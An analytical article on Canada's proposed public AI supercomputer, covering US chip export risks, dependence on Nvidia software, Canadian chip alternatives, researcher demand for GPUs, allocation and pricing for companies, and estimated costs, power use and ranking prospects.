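The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, but not to Canada. So a Canadian university doesn't normally need an American licence to buy Nvidia chips, though a buyer in Canada with a Chinese parent company does.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world, but it exempted Canada and 17 other allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In January 2026 it changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips to China. Canada still appears to have open access in late 2026, but Washington can change the rules without Canada's consent.

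Relations between the Canadian and American governments make that less comfortable than it was. Trade talks collapsed in the summer of 2026, and Prime Minister Mark Carney wrote afterwards that the Americans had pushed for concessions on Canadian sovereignty (Hislop, 2026, *Canada's Data Isn't Sovereign If Trump Can Demand It*). In November, *Trump doesn't want US data centres built in Canada* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the president opposed American companies building data centres there.

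But a ban on chip sales would contradict stated American policy. The National Security Strategy of November 2025, which Appleton quotes, calls for "sole-source contracts for our companies" in agreements with countries that depend on the United States. An administration that wants Canada to buy American technology has little reason to stop selling it. Washington could still use the threat of a ban in negotiations, and the threat would be more effective the more Canada relied on the chips.

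The damage from a ban would depend on its timing. If it came in 2027, after the contribution agreement but before delivery, Canada might have a finished building with no chips to put in it. The "pre-approved agreements" that ISED asked bidders to get from suppliers wouldn't help, because a company can't lawfully honour a contract that its government has forbidden. The operator could limit the loss by taking the chips in several shipments and paying on delivery. Canadian researchers could apply for time on JUPITER in Germany, although that machine also uses Nvidia chips.

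A ban that came after delivery would work slowly, because the chips would keep running and the operator's first problem would be replacing the ones that failed. Stockpiling GPUs would do little good. Suppose the budget buys 6,000 GPUs and 5 percent of those in use fail each year. If the operator runs them all and can't replace any, it has about 4,900 after four years. If it runs 5,400 and keeps 600 as spares, it also has about 4,900 by then, but it has had fewer chips running for most of the first two years.

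Stockpiling cheap but essential parts makes more sense than stockpiling GPUs. One broken network switch or cooling pump can idle dozens of working GPUs, and a few years' supply of switches, pumps, cables and power supplies would cost far less than hundreds of spare GPUs. The operator could also take parts from failed machines to repair others.

The greater danger is the first large replacement of the chips, probably in the early 2030s. A five-year-old AI machine can still do useful work, but it can't compete with new ones, and the government wants Canada to stay competitive. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asked bidders for a plan to refresh the hardware and a preliminary list of vendors. In its FAQ, it also asked them to assess the risks of foreign supply. These requests are sensible, but bidders can't meet them with much confidence while all the leading vendors are subject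 to the same government.

Canada has some bargaining power in a supply dispute because it sells the United States oil, electricity and potash. MacMillan therefore goes too far in arguing that countries with something to withhold can bargain and that Canada can't. But cutting off those exports would also hurt Canadians, so the government would probably do it only in a much larger dispute than one about a supercomputer.

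Khan worries less about a sudden cutoff than about Canadians gradually losing priority. He mentioned AI models and cloud services, but the same could happen with chips. A vendor short of supply might serve its largest customers first, without any ban or announcement. Contracts with fixed delivery dates and penalties offer some protection, but SCIP's operator will be a small customer, and a vendor may prefer to pay the penalty.

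A public machine still puts Canada in a much stronger position than renting computing power abroad. An American cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within hours, while a machine in Kingston would take years to degrade under an American ban on parts. Canada could use that time to negotiate or find other suppliers.

### A vendor stops software updates

Nvidia's chips depend on firmware, on drivers that connect them to the rest of the computer, and on CUDA, the proprietary Nvidia software that most AI researchers' programs use. Critics such as Shannon consider CUDA as serious a dependency as the chips.

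If Nvidia stopped sending updates because of a US government order or a commercial dispute, the machine should still start. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches. Subscription software that must regularly contact the vendor to confirm its licence would pose a greater risk. An operator can avoid this by buying permanent licences that work offline. ISED seems to want this kind of safeguard when it asks that no foreign party be able to restrict use.

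Security would suffer first. A national machine holding companies' confidential work would attract hackers, who would eventually find flaws that the operator couldn't fix. The operator could protect the data by disconnecting the sensitive section from the internet and controlling what enters it, but this would make the section slower and more awkward to use.

Next, the software would fall behind. A doctoral student in 2030 might download a new model that needed a version of CUDA the machine didn't have. The operator's staff could adapt such programs by hand at first, but this would take more of their time as the gap widened, and some projects would have to go elsewhere. Work that relied on older, stable programs, such as many climate simulations, could continue for years.

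The audit rights in the guide would let Canadian experts inspect Nvidia's code but not change what runs on the chips. They could look for hidden risks and work out what an update would change, but they wouldn't have permission to alter the code. The chips also accept only firmware with the vendor's digital signature, so an engineer who found a flaw and wrote a repair still couldn't install it.

A stronger contract would place a copy of the code with a neutral third party and let the operator use and modify it if the vendor ended support. Software companies sometimes accept such terms for important customers. Nvidia has little reason to accept them for one machine in Canada, and the US government could forbid the transfer even if Nvidia agreed.

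Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, is a better protection where it exists. ISED encourages bidders to consider it throughout the system. Slurm, the scheduler on many of the world's supercomputers, is open source. In December 2025, Nvidia bought the company that develops it, but Canadian engineers could maintain their own version if they had to. They would need to be on staff already, which is a good reason to require deep technical expertise, as the guide does.

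### Canadian and alternative chips

Non-Nvidia hardware is the obvious remedy, and Canadian firms have been offering it since before the program opened. In 2024, Paul Slaby of Canada's Semiconductor Council said his members didn't want all the compute money to go to foreign companies (Hemmadi, 2024, *Chip firms push for 'buy Canadian' approach to $2B AI compute plan*).

The choice of Canadian AI chipmakers has since shrunk. In *Did Canada lose its AI chip champions?* (2026), BetaKit editor-in-chief Douglas Soltys wrote that two of them, Untether AI and Taalas, had sold to the American chipmaker AMD. A third, Tenstorrent, started in Toronto in 2016 and moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023, though it still has about 200 employees in Toronto.

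Tenstorrent is now seeking federal contracts for its chips, which it presents as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology. It hired a lobbyist in March 2026 and had met federal officials five times in the six months to November, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts*. A registration it filed on November 4 covers Exabox, a project with equipment in data centres in Markham and downtown Toronto, and a separate commercial data centre with unnamed partners.

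The Canadian Shield Institute objects that economic development policy will "become meaningless" if any company with some operations or history in Canada can qualify for funding. Solomon, the minister, was more relaxed when Soltys asked him about Tenstorrent, saying he wanted such firms to keep hiring in Canada. SCIP's rules are closer to Solomon's view, because ISED gives credit for "Canadian-owned or Canadian-based" hardware suppliers, and Tenstorrent could plausibly claim to be Canadian-based.

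Tenstorrent's chips would give Canada an alternative if Nvidia raised prices or ended support. Tenstorrent also publishes much of its software as open source, so Canadian engineers could maintain it without the company. But the US government can restrict Tenstorrent's exports as easily as Nvidia's. AMD's chips have the same weakness, and even Europe's new LUMI-AI supercomputer, from a French state-owned builder, will use them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

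Canada could in theory license Tenstorrent's designs and have its own chips made. The company was already offering its technology to the federal program on those terms in 2024. But Gaurav Gupta of the research firm Gartner told The Logic that year that custom chips make sense only for buyers that need huge volumes, and one supercomputer would need far too few. The factory would still be in another country and rely on foreign machines.

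Tenstorrent says its products are cheaper and more efficient than its competitors'. For a research machine, a chip's price matters less than how well it runs researchers' existing software. If an alternative chip cost 40 percent less than Nvidia's but ran that software at half the speed, the same money would buy about 1.7 times as many chips, which together would do about 17 percent less work. Programmers might close the gap by adapting their code, but that takes months of skilled labour for each large program, and Canada is short of people who can do it.

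A less familiar system would also take longer to get running, making ISED's 18-month target harder to meet. A bidder that built the whole machine from alternative chips would take a large risk for partial protection.

Canadian suppliers have a better chance of providing the parts other than GPUs. In Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*, Hojjat Salemi of Ranovus, an Ottawa company that makes optical links for data centres, argues that smaller Canadian firms across the supply chain could together replace a standard Nvidia system. He has products to sell, and his claim can't extend to the GPUs. But the operator could more easily repair Canadian cooling equipment, cables, servers and optical links during a trade dispute, and a nearby supplier could replace failed pumps and switches that would otherwise leave working chips idle.

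The operator could install a few alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs in SCIP's testbed and pay programmers to adapt a handful of widely used research programs to them. If the results were good, it could order more at the first large replacement in the early 2030s, when a credible second supplier would also help it bargain with Nvidia.

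## Who needs the machine and who would get time on it

Canadian control of the supercomputer includes deciding who may use it, and ISED has put off most of that decision. The main argument for the machine is that Canadian researchers don't have enough computing power. The best public evidence comes from an annual competition for time on existing machines, which shows a shortage of GPUs. But a few thousand more GPUs would have covered all the GPU time researchers requested in 2025, so a large new machine could also have room for companies.

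### The machines researchers use now

Canadian academics can apply to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada for time on a network of university machines, five of which offer GPUs. Four of the five were new in 2025, and the other, Narval in Quebec, is older. The new machines were part of a $225 million replacement of older systems, paid for by federal, provincial and institutional sources, according to the Alliance's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*.

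The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) measures GPU capacity in reference GPU units, which give faster chips more weight. Its report on the 2025 competition lists Fir, the Simon Fraser machine, at 7,808 units. Fir has 640 Nvidia H100 GPUs, so each counts for 12.2 units. Dividing the other new machines' capacity by 12.2 gives almost exactly whole numbers, which suggests that those machines also use H100s. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists H100s in one of them, Trillium.

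The table uses that conversion for all the Alliance's figures, so each number is a quantity of H100s running for a full year. The first column of numbers therefore estimates how many chips the four new machines have, but for Narval, whose chips are slower, it gives only the equivalent in H100s.

| Machine | Where | GPUs available | GPUs requested | GPUs granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | Simon Fraser University | 640 | 1,428 | 438 |
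| Rorqual | Calcul Québec | 324 | 785 | 262 |
| Nibi | University of Waterloo | 288 | 594 | 211 |
| Trillium | University of Toronto | 240 | 309 | 105 |
| Narval | Calcul Québec | 104 | 479 | 105 |
| Total | | 1,596 | 3,595 | 1,121 |

The same five machines supplied the GPUs for the 2026 competition, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC available resources*. The list omits the clusters that serve the three national AI institutes (TamIA for Mila, Killarney for the Vector Institute and Vulcan for Amii), so the public total is higher than the total in the table.

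More GPUs should arrive before SCIP's do. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records an $83.6 million agreement for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada to expand AI computing between April 2025 and March 2028. In *The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*, the Alliance offered up to $40 million in 2025–26 for new GPU clusters and invited seven institutions to propose them. That $40 million may be part of the $83.6 million. Western News reported in May that the Alliance was putting $15 million into a new infrastructure grid.

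### How much GPU time researchers ask for

In 2025, researchers submitted 702 projects to the competition. They received 31 percent of the GPU time they requested, leaving a shortfall equivalent to nearly 2,500 H100 GPUs. In 2024, they received 21 percent.

The shortage is not new. Between 2016 and 2024 the Alliance granted less than a quarter of the GPU time requested in every year except 2017. Requests grew from 1,357 GPU-years in 2016 to 12,885 in 2020, then fell by about 30 percent to 8,947 in 2024. (These figures count each GPU equally, whatever its speed, so they can't be compared directly with the table.)

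The new machines tripled capacity, measured in reference units, between 2024 and 2025, and requests rose by 83 percent. Some researchers had probably given up asking for time they didn't expect to get, and others may have asked for more because more was available. Either way, the number of requests depends partly on supply, so a much larger machine would probably attract many that nobody makes today.

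The Alliance reports that applicants find it hard to estimate how many GPUs they will use, and that most ask for too many and then don't use all they get. The competition also encourages large requests, because a laboratory that needs 10 GPUs and expects to get a third of its request has a reason to ask for 30. Reviewers try to limit excess requests by checking each applicant's past use and technical justification.

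Applicants in 2025 asked for 2.25 times the network's entire GPU capacity, so inflated requests could explain the whole shortage only if applicants had asked for more than twice what they needed. Even then, their real needs would have left nothing for people outside the competition. The Alliance awarded only 70 percent of its GPU capacity to applicants. Other researchers can use the rest when it is free, with no guarantee of how much they will get.

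In 2025, the new machines had enough CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most scientific software, to meet every request with nearly 30 percent to spare. The Alliance still granted only 84 percent of the CPU time requested, because it reduces requests according to their scores and size. So even with a larger network, it would still have refused some of the requested GPU time. The claim that Canadian researchers lack computing power now applies much more to GPUs than to CPUs.

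Many of the projects are small. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) reports an allocation made in April 2026 to Neethirajan, who uses AI to study the welfare of dairy cattle and poultry at Dalhousie University. He won 10 reference units of GPU time for a year, which is less than one H100 provides, and the equivalent of 558 CPU cores for a year. A researcher like him needs a reliable share of an ordinary cluster, which an expansion of Narval or Fir could provide as well as a national supercomputer could.

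The competition provides the least data on the people who would benefit most from SCIP. It can't measure demand for very large jobs, because Fir is the largest machine on offer and nobody has a reason to apply for a run on 5,000 GPUs. It also leaves out companies, since it serves faculty members and their research groups, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*.

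If SCIP's machine had 10,000 GPUs, each only as fast as an H100, it would have more than six times the combined capacity of the five machines and nearly three times what researchers requested in 2025. If requests kept growing by 83 percent a year, they would reach about 22,000 H100s by 2028, more than twice the machine's capacity. If requests stayed flat, the machine would need many new users to fill it. The 83 percent growth rate is a poor basis for a forecast because it comes from a single year and follows four years of mostly lower requests. ISED would be wise to see whether demand keeps growing on the 2025 machines before it sets the size of later phases.

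### What rankings and consultations add

Supporters of SCIP often point to Canada's low position in the TOP500 rankings. Hemmadi reported that Canada had none of the world's 50 most powerful machines in November 2025. The Fir supercomputer ranked 78th in June 2025, 87th in November 2025 and 105th in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Simon Fraser University/Digital Research Alliance of Canada*. Hemmadi mistakenly gave 78th as its November rank.

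The mistake is understandable, because Telus's commercial system in Rimouski, Quebec, did rank 78th that November, according to iPhone in Canada's *Telus Built Canada’s Fastest AI Supercomputer, Benchmark Data Shows* (2025). Simon Fraser's September announcement of Fir, *Canada's fastest academic supercomputer is now online at SFU after $80M upgrades* (Education News Canada, 2025), had also used the June ranking.

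Trillium's GPU section fell from 175th to 197th between November 2025 and June 2026, and Fir lost 27 places in its first year. Both fell because other countries and companies kept adding faster machines. SCIP's operator should expect a similar drop after 2028, so a place in the top 10 on opening day would be a weak measure of success.

The rankings use one benchmark, which measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of equations. AI training uses different arithmetic and may make different demands on the links between chips. By the estimate above, Rorqual has about a third more GPUs than Trillium, but its GPU section scored lower, at 6.97 petaflops compared with Trillium's 9.49. Rorqual may still be more useful to a researcher waiting for a GPU.

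The list also includes only machines whose owners chose to submit results, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) points out. Many commercial AI systems are missing, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* reports that most of China's recent machines are too. Canada's true position could therefore be lower than its rank. The rank also doesn't show whether Canadian researchers are short of computing power. For example, the Telus machine improves Canada's standing but doesn't help a professor who can't afford to rent it.

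Consultations are weaker evidence of need. Many of the universities that complained of scarce, expensive GPUs in the 2024 federal consultation hoped to receive the money. The Alliance ran its own call for input from March 11 to April 23, 2025, but it asked for proposed solutions, partnership opportunities and expressions of interest, which attract people with something to sell. The partnership offers it received are good evidence that suppliers wanted to take part, but they are little help in estimating how many researchers need 1,000 GPUs at once.

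A better survey would ask research groups for the largest job they have run, the largest they would run if they could, and what they did instead. ISED could check the answers against the three sample workloads that every bidder had to describe. If most groups stopped at 64 GPUs because their software became inefficient, Canada would need programmers as much as GPUs. If they stopped because no machine could run a larger job, the case for SCIP would be much stronger.

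### How researchers would get time

The provider of the National Service Layer will allocate time on the machine, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) had not announced a provider by early December 2026. According to its program guide, ISED wants this layer to fit the new machine into the country's existing allocation systems, so the Alliance's competition is the most likely starting point, whoever wins the contract.

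A professor who wants a large share of today's machines goes through these steps:

1. The professor applies in the fall for at least 25 reference units of GPU time, or about two H100s for a year. The latest deadline was November 3, 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*.
2. Volunteer experts score the project out of 5 for its scientific merit, its feasibility and how well the request suits it. More than 100 of them sit on ten committees, organized by discipline.
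3. Technical staff check that the software will run efficiently and recommend a machine.
4. The Alliance reduces the request according to its score, its size, the group's past use and other factors.
5. The award starts in April and lasts a year.

The system is fair to small and medium projects, and reviewers judge the project instead of the professor's whole research program. But it is slow for AI. A student with a promising idea in December has to wait until the next fall to apply and the following April to start, and can use only leftover computing time until then. By that point, another group may have published the result.

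It also isn't designed for very large runs. An award of 20 GPUs for a year comes to 175,200 GPU-hours, enough to use 1,000 GPUs for just over a week. A machine with 10,000 GPUs could handle that, but the operator would have to clear 1,000 of them at once, which delays everyone else. A group with many small jobs can run fewer of them if its request is cut, but a group that receives only a third of the time it needs for one large training run can't finish it, which may make the whole award useless. The provider should therefore judge the largest runs separately and approve or refuse them in full.

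The operator could also set aside fixed periods for large jobs. Reserving all 10,000 GPUs for four days a month would take 11.5 million GPU-hours a year, or 13 percent of the total. Smaller users would know when to expect delays, and groups with large jobs would know when to be ready.

### Walls between users and shares for hosts

ISED wants separate environments for open research, companies and sensitive data. These will protect users from one another, but fixing the size of each environment would waste computing time. Suppose the operator gives 7,000 GPUs to open research, 2,000 to companies and 1,000 to hospitals and other users with sensitive data. No open research job could then use more than 7,000 GPUs. If companies used only half of their share, 1,000 GPUs would sit idle, almost as many as the Alliance granted to all applicants in 2025.

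The operator could avoid most of this by moving idle GPUs between environments after erasing the last user's data. The guide allows this, since ISED asks how bidders will separate the environments but doesn't require separate hardware. Hospitals may still insist on their own machines for patient records. Moving GPUs also takes staff time and can lead to mistakes, so the smallest and most sensitive environment is probably the best candidate for permanently separate hardware.

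Institutions that host or help pay for the machine may also want a reserved share. The Alliance's network already has a similar arrangement on Arbutus, a cloud system at the University of Victoria. An astronomy project and a physics project contributed their own hardware to it, and the Alliance no longer allocates that hardware through its competition. This is reasonable when a project pays for the equipment it uses.

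It would be harder to justify for SCIP, because a partner could contribute much less than its time on the machine was worth. For example, a province that paid $50 million towards an $890 million machine might ask for 10 percent of the time for its own universities, almost twice its share of the cost. ISED rewards bidders for attracting such money and sets no limit in the guide on how much time contributors may reserve. ISED could set one in the contribution agreement and require the operator to publish every reserved share, including its own.

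### What companies would pay

ISED wants the industry portion to support companies doing advanced research and development, which excludes a firm that only needs chips to serve its customers. The guide doesn't set a fixed share for industry or a price.

A machine with 10,000 GPUs provides 87.6 million GPU-hours a year if every GPU runs all the time. If the operator reserved 20 percent of those hours for companies and sold them all at $3 each, it would earn about $53 million a year. Actual revenue would be lower, because machines need maintenance and demand varies.

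The Alliance values one reference unit at $1,167 a year, including the cost of buying and operating its machines. At that rate, an H100 costs roughly $14,200 a year, or $1.63 an hour, and the industry portion would cost roughly $28.5 million a year, whether or not companies used it.

| Share of industry hours sold | Revenue at $3 an hour | Left after $28.5 million in costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $52.6 million | $24.1 million |
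| 80 percent | $42.0 million | $13.5 million |
| 60 percent | $31.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 40 percent | $21.0 million | A loss of $7.5 million |

The operator would break even by selling about 54 percent of the hours. The real threshold could be lower, since SCIP's federal funding will cover much of the purchase price, or higher, since newer chips cost more than H100s. The Alliance also warns that its values aren't market prices. The operator could give researchers any hours that companies don't buy. It would lose the revenue, but the public would still get some use from the chips.

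Buyers may be hard to find at $3 an hour, because a start-up with the AI Compute Access Fund's 80 percent subsidy would pay less than that at any Canadian-owned cloud charging under $15. The supercomputer would attract mainly companies that couldn't get the subsidy, couldn't find a cloud with available chips, or needed more connected GPUs than a cloud would rent them.

Companies may also use the machine without paying. ISED wants bidders to support joint research between companies and universities, and SHARCNET describes today's competition as open to faculty "and their collaborators." A start-up could ask a professor to apply, train its model in the professor's name and keep the product. The fairest rule would give free time to work that both partners agree to publish and charge for work that the company keeps secret, even when a professor takes part.

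Revenue also gives the operator a reason to favour companies. Doubling the industry share to 40 percent would bring in up to $105 million a year, which would be tempting once federal funding ends in 2033. ISED could prevent this by capping the industry share, and the cap should stay in place after the funding ends.

### Whose work comes first

In the guide, ISED describes the machine as meeting the needs of researchers "in addition to" industrial research and development. This is the closest it comes to setting an order of priority. The wording suggests that researchers come first, but it doesn't settle who would get access when both groups want the same chips at the same time.

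The Alliance's leaders want something similar. Ross and Hamdullahpur argue that public computing must "remain publicly owned" and serve the national interest. In its slides, the Alliance proposes to extend its services to "academic, government and industry-academic research." That list doesn't include companies working alone, so the Alliance's position is a little closer to the universities' than ISED's is.

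Start-ups need computing time more urgently than professors do, since a company may fail while it waits for chips, whereas a professor can usually publish a year later. But a start-up keeps most of the benefit of the public computing it gets, and it can get subsidies that a professor can't. Start-ups therefore have a good claim to some time on the machine, especially for large training runs, but not to first place in the queue.

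How much the two groups compete depends on the size of the machine. With 10,000 GPUs, a 20 percent industry share would leave 8,000 for researchers, more than double what they asked for in 2025. With 3,000, it would leave 2,400, slightly fewer than the number researchers requested and the Alliance refused that year. On a large machine, the conflict is mostly about timing. A company that pays for 2,000 GPUs starting on Monday can't get them if a climate model is using the whole machine until Thursday. The operator will need a rule for scheduling conflicts before it signs its first commercial customer.

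Government departments have a weaker claim to time on the machine. ISED named public research and industrial research as its two uses. Federal scientists' work could count as public research, but a department's chatbot for taxpayers wouldn't count as either. The separate secure facility planned in 2024 could take some government research, if it still goes ahead.

AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, has no reserved share of the machine's time. ISED lists the "safe, ethical, and responsible use of AI" among the activities it can fund, but no bidder appears to have publicly proposed reserving time for safety research. Under the Alliance's current system, a safety project would probably go to the computer science and mathematics committee and compete with every other machine learning proposal.

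That may be enough for small projects, but the annual schedule could delay a team that wanted to test a newly released model until the model was obsolete. The provider could reserve 1 percent of the machine for such urgent work, with a small panel deciding on requests within days. On a machine of 10,000 GPUs, that would be 100 GPUs, equal to about 9 percent of everything the Alliance granted in 2025.

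## What $890 million can buy, and for how long

At late-2026 prices, SCIP's budget would buy roughly 3,200 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, with a plausible range of 2,200 to 5,100, so it probably can't pay for a machine with 10,000. The smaller number could still be enough for Canadian researchers, because each new chip does far more AI work than one of the H100s in today's university machines.

### How many GPUs

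Dividing the budget by the price of a chip greatly overestimates how many chips the program can buy. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge large buyers US$55,000 for each Rubin GPU, its newest design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.40 to the US dollar, that is $77,000 each, so $890 million spent entirely on GPUs would buy more than 11,500.

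But Nvidia sells these chips mainly in racks, which are cabinets of 72 GPUs wired together. Morgan Stanley puts a complete rack at about US$7.8 million, or US$108,000 per GPU, because the buyer also pays for memory, ordinary processors, switches and power supplies. The operator then has to connect the racks to one another, store the data and remove the heat. It also needs money for staff, electricity and perhaps a building. A better estimate therefore uses this formula:

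**GPUs = (budget × share spent on equipment) ÷ full cost per installed GPU**

The rack prices in the table are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The low case uses the article's top price, and the high case uses the middle of its usual range of US$5 million to US$7 million. The equipment shares and the allowances for networks, storage and cooling are assumptions.

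| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on equipment | 60 percent | 70 percent | 80 percent |
| Equipment budget | $534 million | $623 million | $712 million |
| Price of a 72-GPU Rubin rack | US$8.8 million | US$7.8 million | US$6 million |
| Added for networks, storage and cooling | 40 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| Full cost per GPU | $240,000 | $197,000 | $140,000 |
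| GPUs | about 2,200 | about 3,200 | about 5,100 |

In the middle case, the machine would fill 44 racks. A university might get fewer for the same money, because Morgan Stanley's price is for cloud companies that order thousands of racks. The middle case would also fall to about 2,900 GPUs if the US dollar cost C$1.50, and rise to 3,400 if it cost C$1.30.

Morgan Stanley puts a rack of GB300s, the previous generation, at about US$4 million, which would raise the middle case to 6,200 GPUs. But the other Tom's Hardware article puts the same rack at US$6 million to US$6.5 million, and at that price the money would buy only about 3,900. Published prices for a product already on sale differ by more than half, which may explain why ISED didn't fix a number of GPUs in April.

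If Bell's offer to finance the Kingston building let Queen's University spend 80 percent of the budget on equipment instead of 70, the university could buy about 450 more GPUs, according to the same formula. Any rent it paid Bell would reduce that gain.

NVIDIA advertises that Rubin racks can train a model with a quarter of the GPUs that its Blackwell generation needs, and Blackwell is newer than the H100. Few research programs will gain as much as NVIDIA claims. But even if each Rubin GPU replaced only four H100s, the middle-case machine would match about 12,600 H100s, more than three times what researchers requested in 2025.

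### What it costs to run

A GB300 rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). Rubin racks will probably draw more. At 200 kilowatts each, 44 racks would need 8.8 megawatts, and storage and other equipment would bring the computing load to about 10 megawatts.

A load of 20 megawatts is a useful upper limit. It would support about 6,300 GPUs, more than the high case, or a smaller machine that expands later. With a PUE of 1.2, the facility would draw 24 megawatts, or about 210,000 megawatt-hours a year at full load. The costs below assume that usage and industrial rates of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour in British Columbia and 11 cents in Ontario.

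| Computing load | Electricity a year | Cost in British Columbia | Cost in Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 105,000 megawatt-hours | $8.4 million | $11.6 million |
| 20 megawatts | 210,000 megawatt-hours | $16.8 million | $23.1 million |

The actual rate will depend on the site and on whether the operator can cut its power use at peak hours. For comparison, Data Gravity cites an American industrial average of 9.17 US cents for June 2026. At that rate, the larger load would cost about $27 million a year.

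A lower electricity rate would save more than a lower PUE. For a 10-megawatt load in British Columbia, having Simon Fraser's PUE of 1.07 instead of 1.2 would save about $900,000 a year, while moving the same load from Ontario to British Columbia would save more than $3 million.

Electricity is only part of the running cost. If the operator employs 60 people at $150,000 each, staff would cost $9 million a year. If maintenance and software support cost 3 percent of the equipment's price each year, they would add about $19 million. With $10 million for electricity, the total would be about $38 million a year. A machine that opened in the fall of 2028 would run for about four and a half years before the federal money ends in March 2033, so it would need roughly $171 million to operate until then.

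That is more than ISED's usual 15 percent limit on operating expenditures, which comes to $133.5 million if it applies to the whole budget, but just under the 20 percent that ISED sometimes allows. If the limit covers only overhead, as seems more likely, the bill isn't a problem. If it covers everything, the operator would need ISED's permission for the higher limit or other funding.

After equipment and running costs, the middle case leaves about $96 million for the building, the power connection and staff before opening. At Brookfield's construction figure of $10 million a megawatt, a new 10-megawatt building would cost $100 million, slightly more than the whole amount. The budget is therefore enough only if the bidder has a suitable building or a partner willing to pay for one.

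These figures also allow a rough test of the claim that clouds are too expensive. If all 3,200 GPUs ran continuously until March 2033, the $890 million would come to about $7 per GPU-hour. At 80 percent use, it would be $9. Data Gravity lists rental prices starting at about US$10.50 ($14.70) an hour for a GB200, an older and slower chip. A multi-year contract would lower the rental price, and the $890 million excludes the National Service Layer, but the gap is large enough to support the universities' argument if the operator keeps the machine busy.

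### How it compares with other machines

The table converts foreign prices at $1.62 to the euro and $1.85 to the pound. The euro rate combines the assumed US dollar rate with the conversion in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026).

| Machine | Cost | Chips | Power | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, middle case | $890 million, including operation to 2033 | About 3,200 Nvidia Rubin | About 10 megawatts | 2028 |
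| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million ($416 million) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | About 5 megawatts | July 2025 |
| LUMI-AI, Finland | €387.8 million ($630 million), including maintenance | AMD MI430X, number not stated | Not stated | Second half of 2027 |
| Equinox, Argonne National Laboratory, United States | Not stated | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 19 megawatts (estimate) | Planned for 2026 |
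| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory, United States | Not stated | 100,000 Nvidia | About 190 megawatts (estimate) | Planned |
| Bell's commercial site, Saskatchewan | About $50 billion | Not stated | 1,200 megawatts | Planned |

The American power estimates assume that each GPU draws as much power as one in a GB300 rack. Solstice would have about 30 times as many GPUs as the middle-case Canadian machine. The U.S. government is also paying for research to run on such machines. It has committed more than US$5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science, and announced its first 278 projects (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

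LUMI-AI is the closest match, since its price is almost the same as the middle case's equipment budget. But European prices usually cover less than SCIP's budget does. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, specifies that the budgets for earlier European machines cover acquisition but not operating costs.

The Finnish project also suggests that SCIP's schedule is tight. Finland won the right to host the machine in December 2024, the call for tenders opened in May 2025, and the European supercomputing body signed the contract on August 31, 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Users should get access in the second half of 2027. The tender took 15 months, and delivery will take up to 16 more. If SCIP's winner begins a tender of that length only after signing with ISED, it will have three of its 18 months left to install a supercomputer. To meet the deadline,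 it would need to have chosen its supplier before signing.

### Whether it could rank in the top 10

The Queen's–Simon Fraser bid aims for a top-10 supercomputer, a target that has become harder to reach since January 2026. Top-10 systems then typically ran at about 250 to 300 petaflops. By June, tenth place required 434.9 petaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), which is 19 times the speed of Canada's fastest machine as of January.

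The threshold may not keep rising that fast. TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the ten leading systems hadn't changed since June and that only 27 machines on the whole list were new, the fewest ever. But Europe alone expects to add two strong competitors in 2027, LUMI-AI and France's Alice Recoque. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) describes Alice Recoque as Europe's second exascale system, meaning it can exceed 1,000 petaflops. If both outrank the current ninth-placed machine, today's ninth and tenth will drop out of the top ten, and newcomers from the United States and Asia could push the threshold higher.

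Canada's ability to reach 434.9 petaflops depends more on the type of chip than on the budget, because the ranking tests high-precision arithmetic. Trillium's GPU section scored 9.49 petaflops with about 240 H100s, roughly 40 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) per chip. At that rate, a machine would need 11,000 H100s to reach the target. The middle-case machine has 3,200 GPUs, so each would have to score 136 teraflops, more than three times as much. That is unlikely, because Rubin's big gains are in low-precision AI work.

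A builder that cared about rank could choose chips with stronger high-precision performance. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Eviden unveil Europe's second exascale system* describes the MI430X, the AMD chip in Alice Recoque, as tailored for traditional supercomputing but also useful for AI. Alice Recoque will need 94 racks and about 12 megawatts. LUMI-AI will use the same chip, and CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer* says it should have nearly twice the traditional computing capability of the current LUMI. LUMI scores about 380 petaflops, so LUMI-AI might score a little over 700, which would have ranked it sixth in November 2026.

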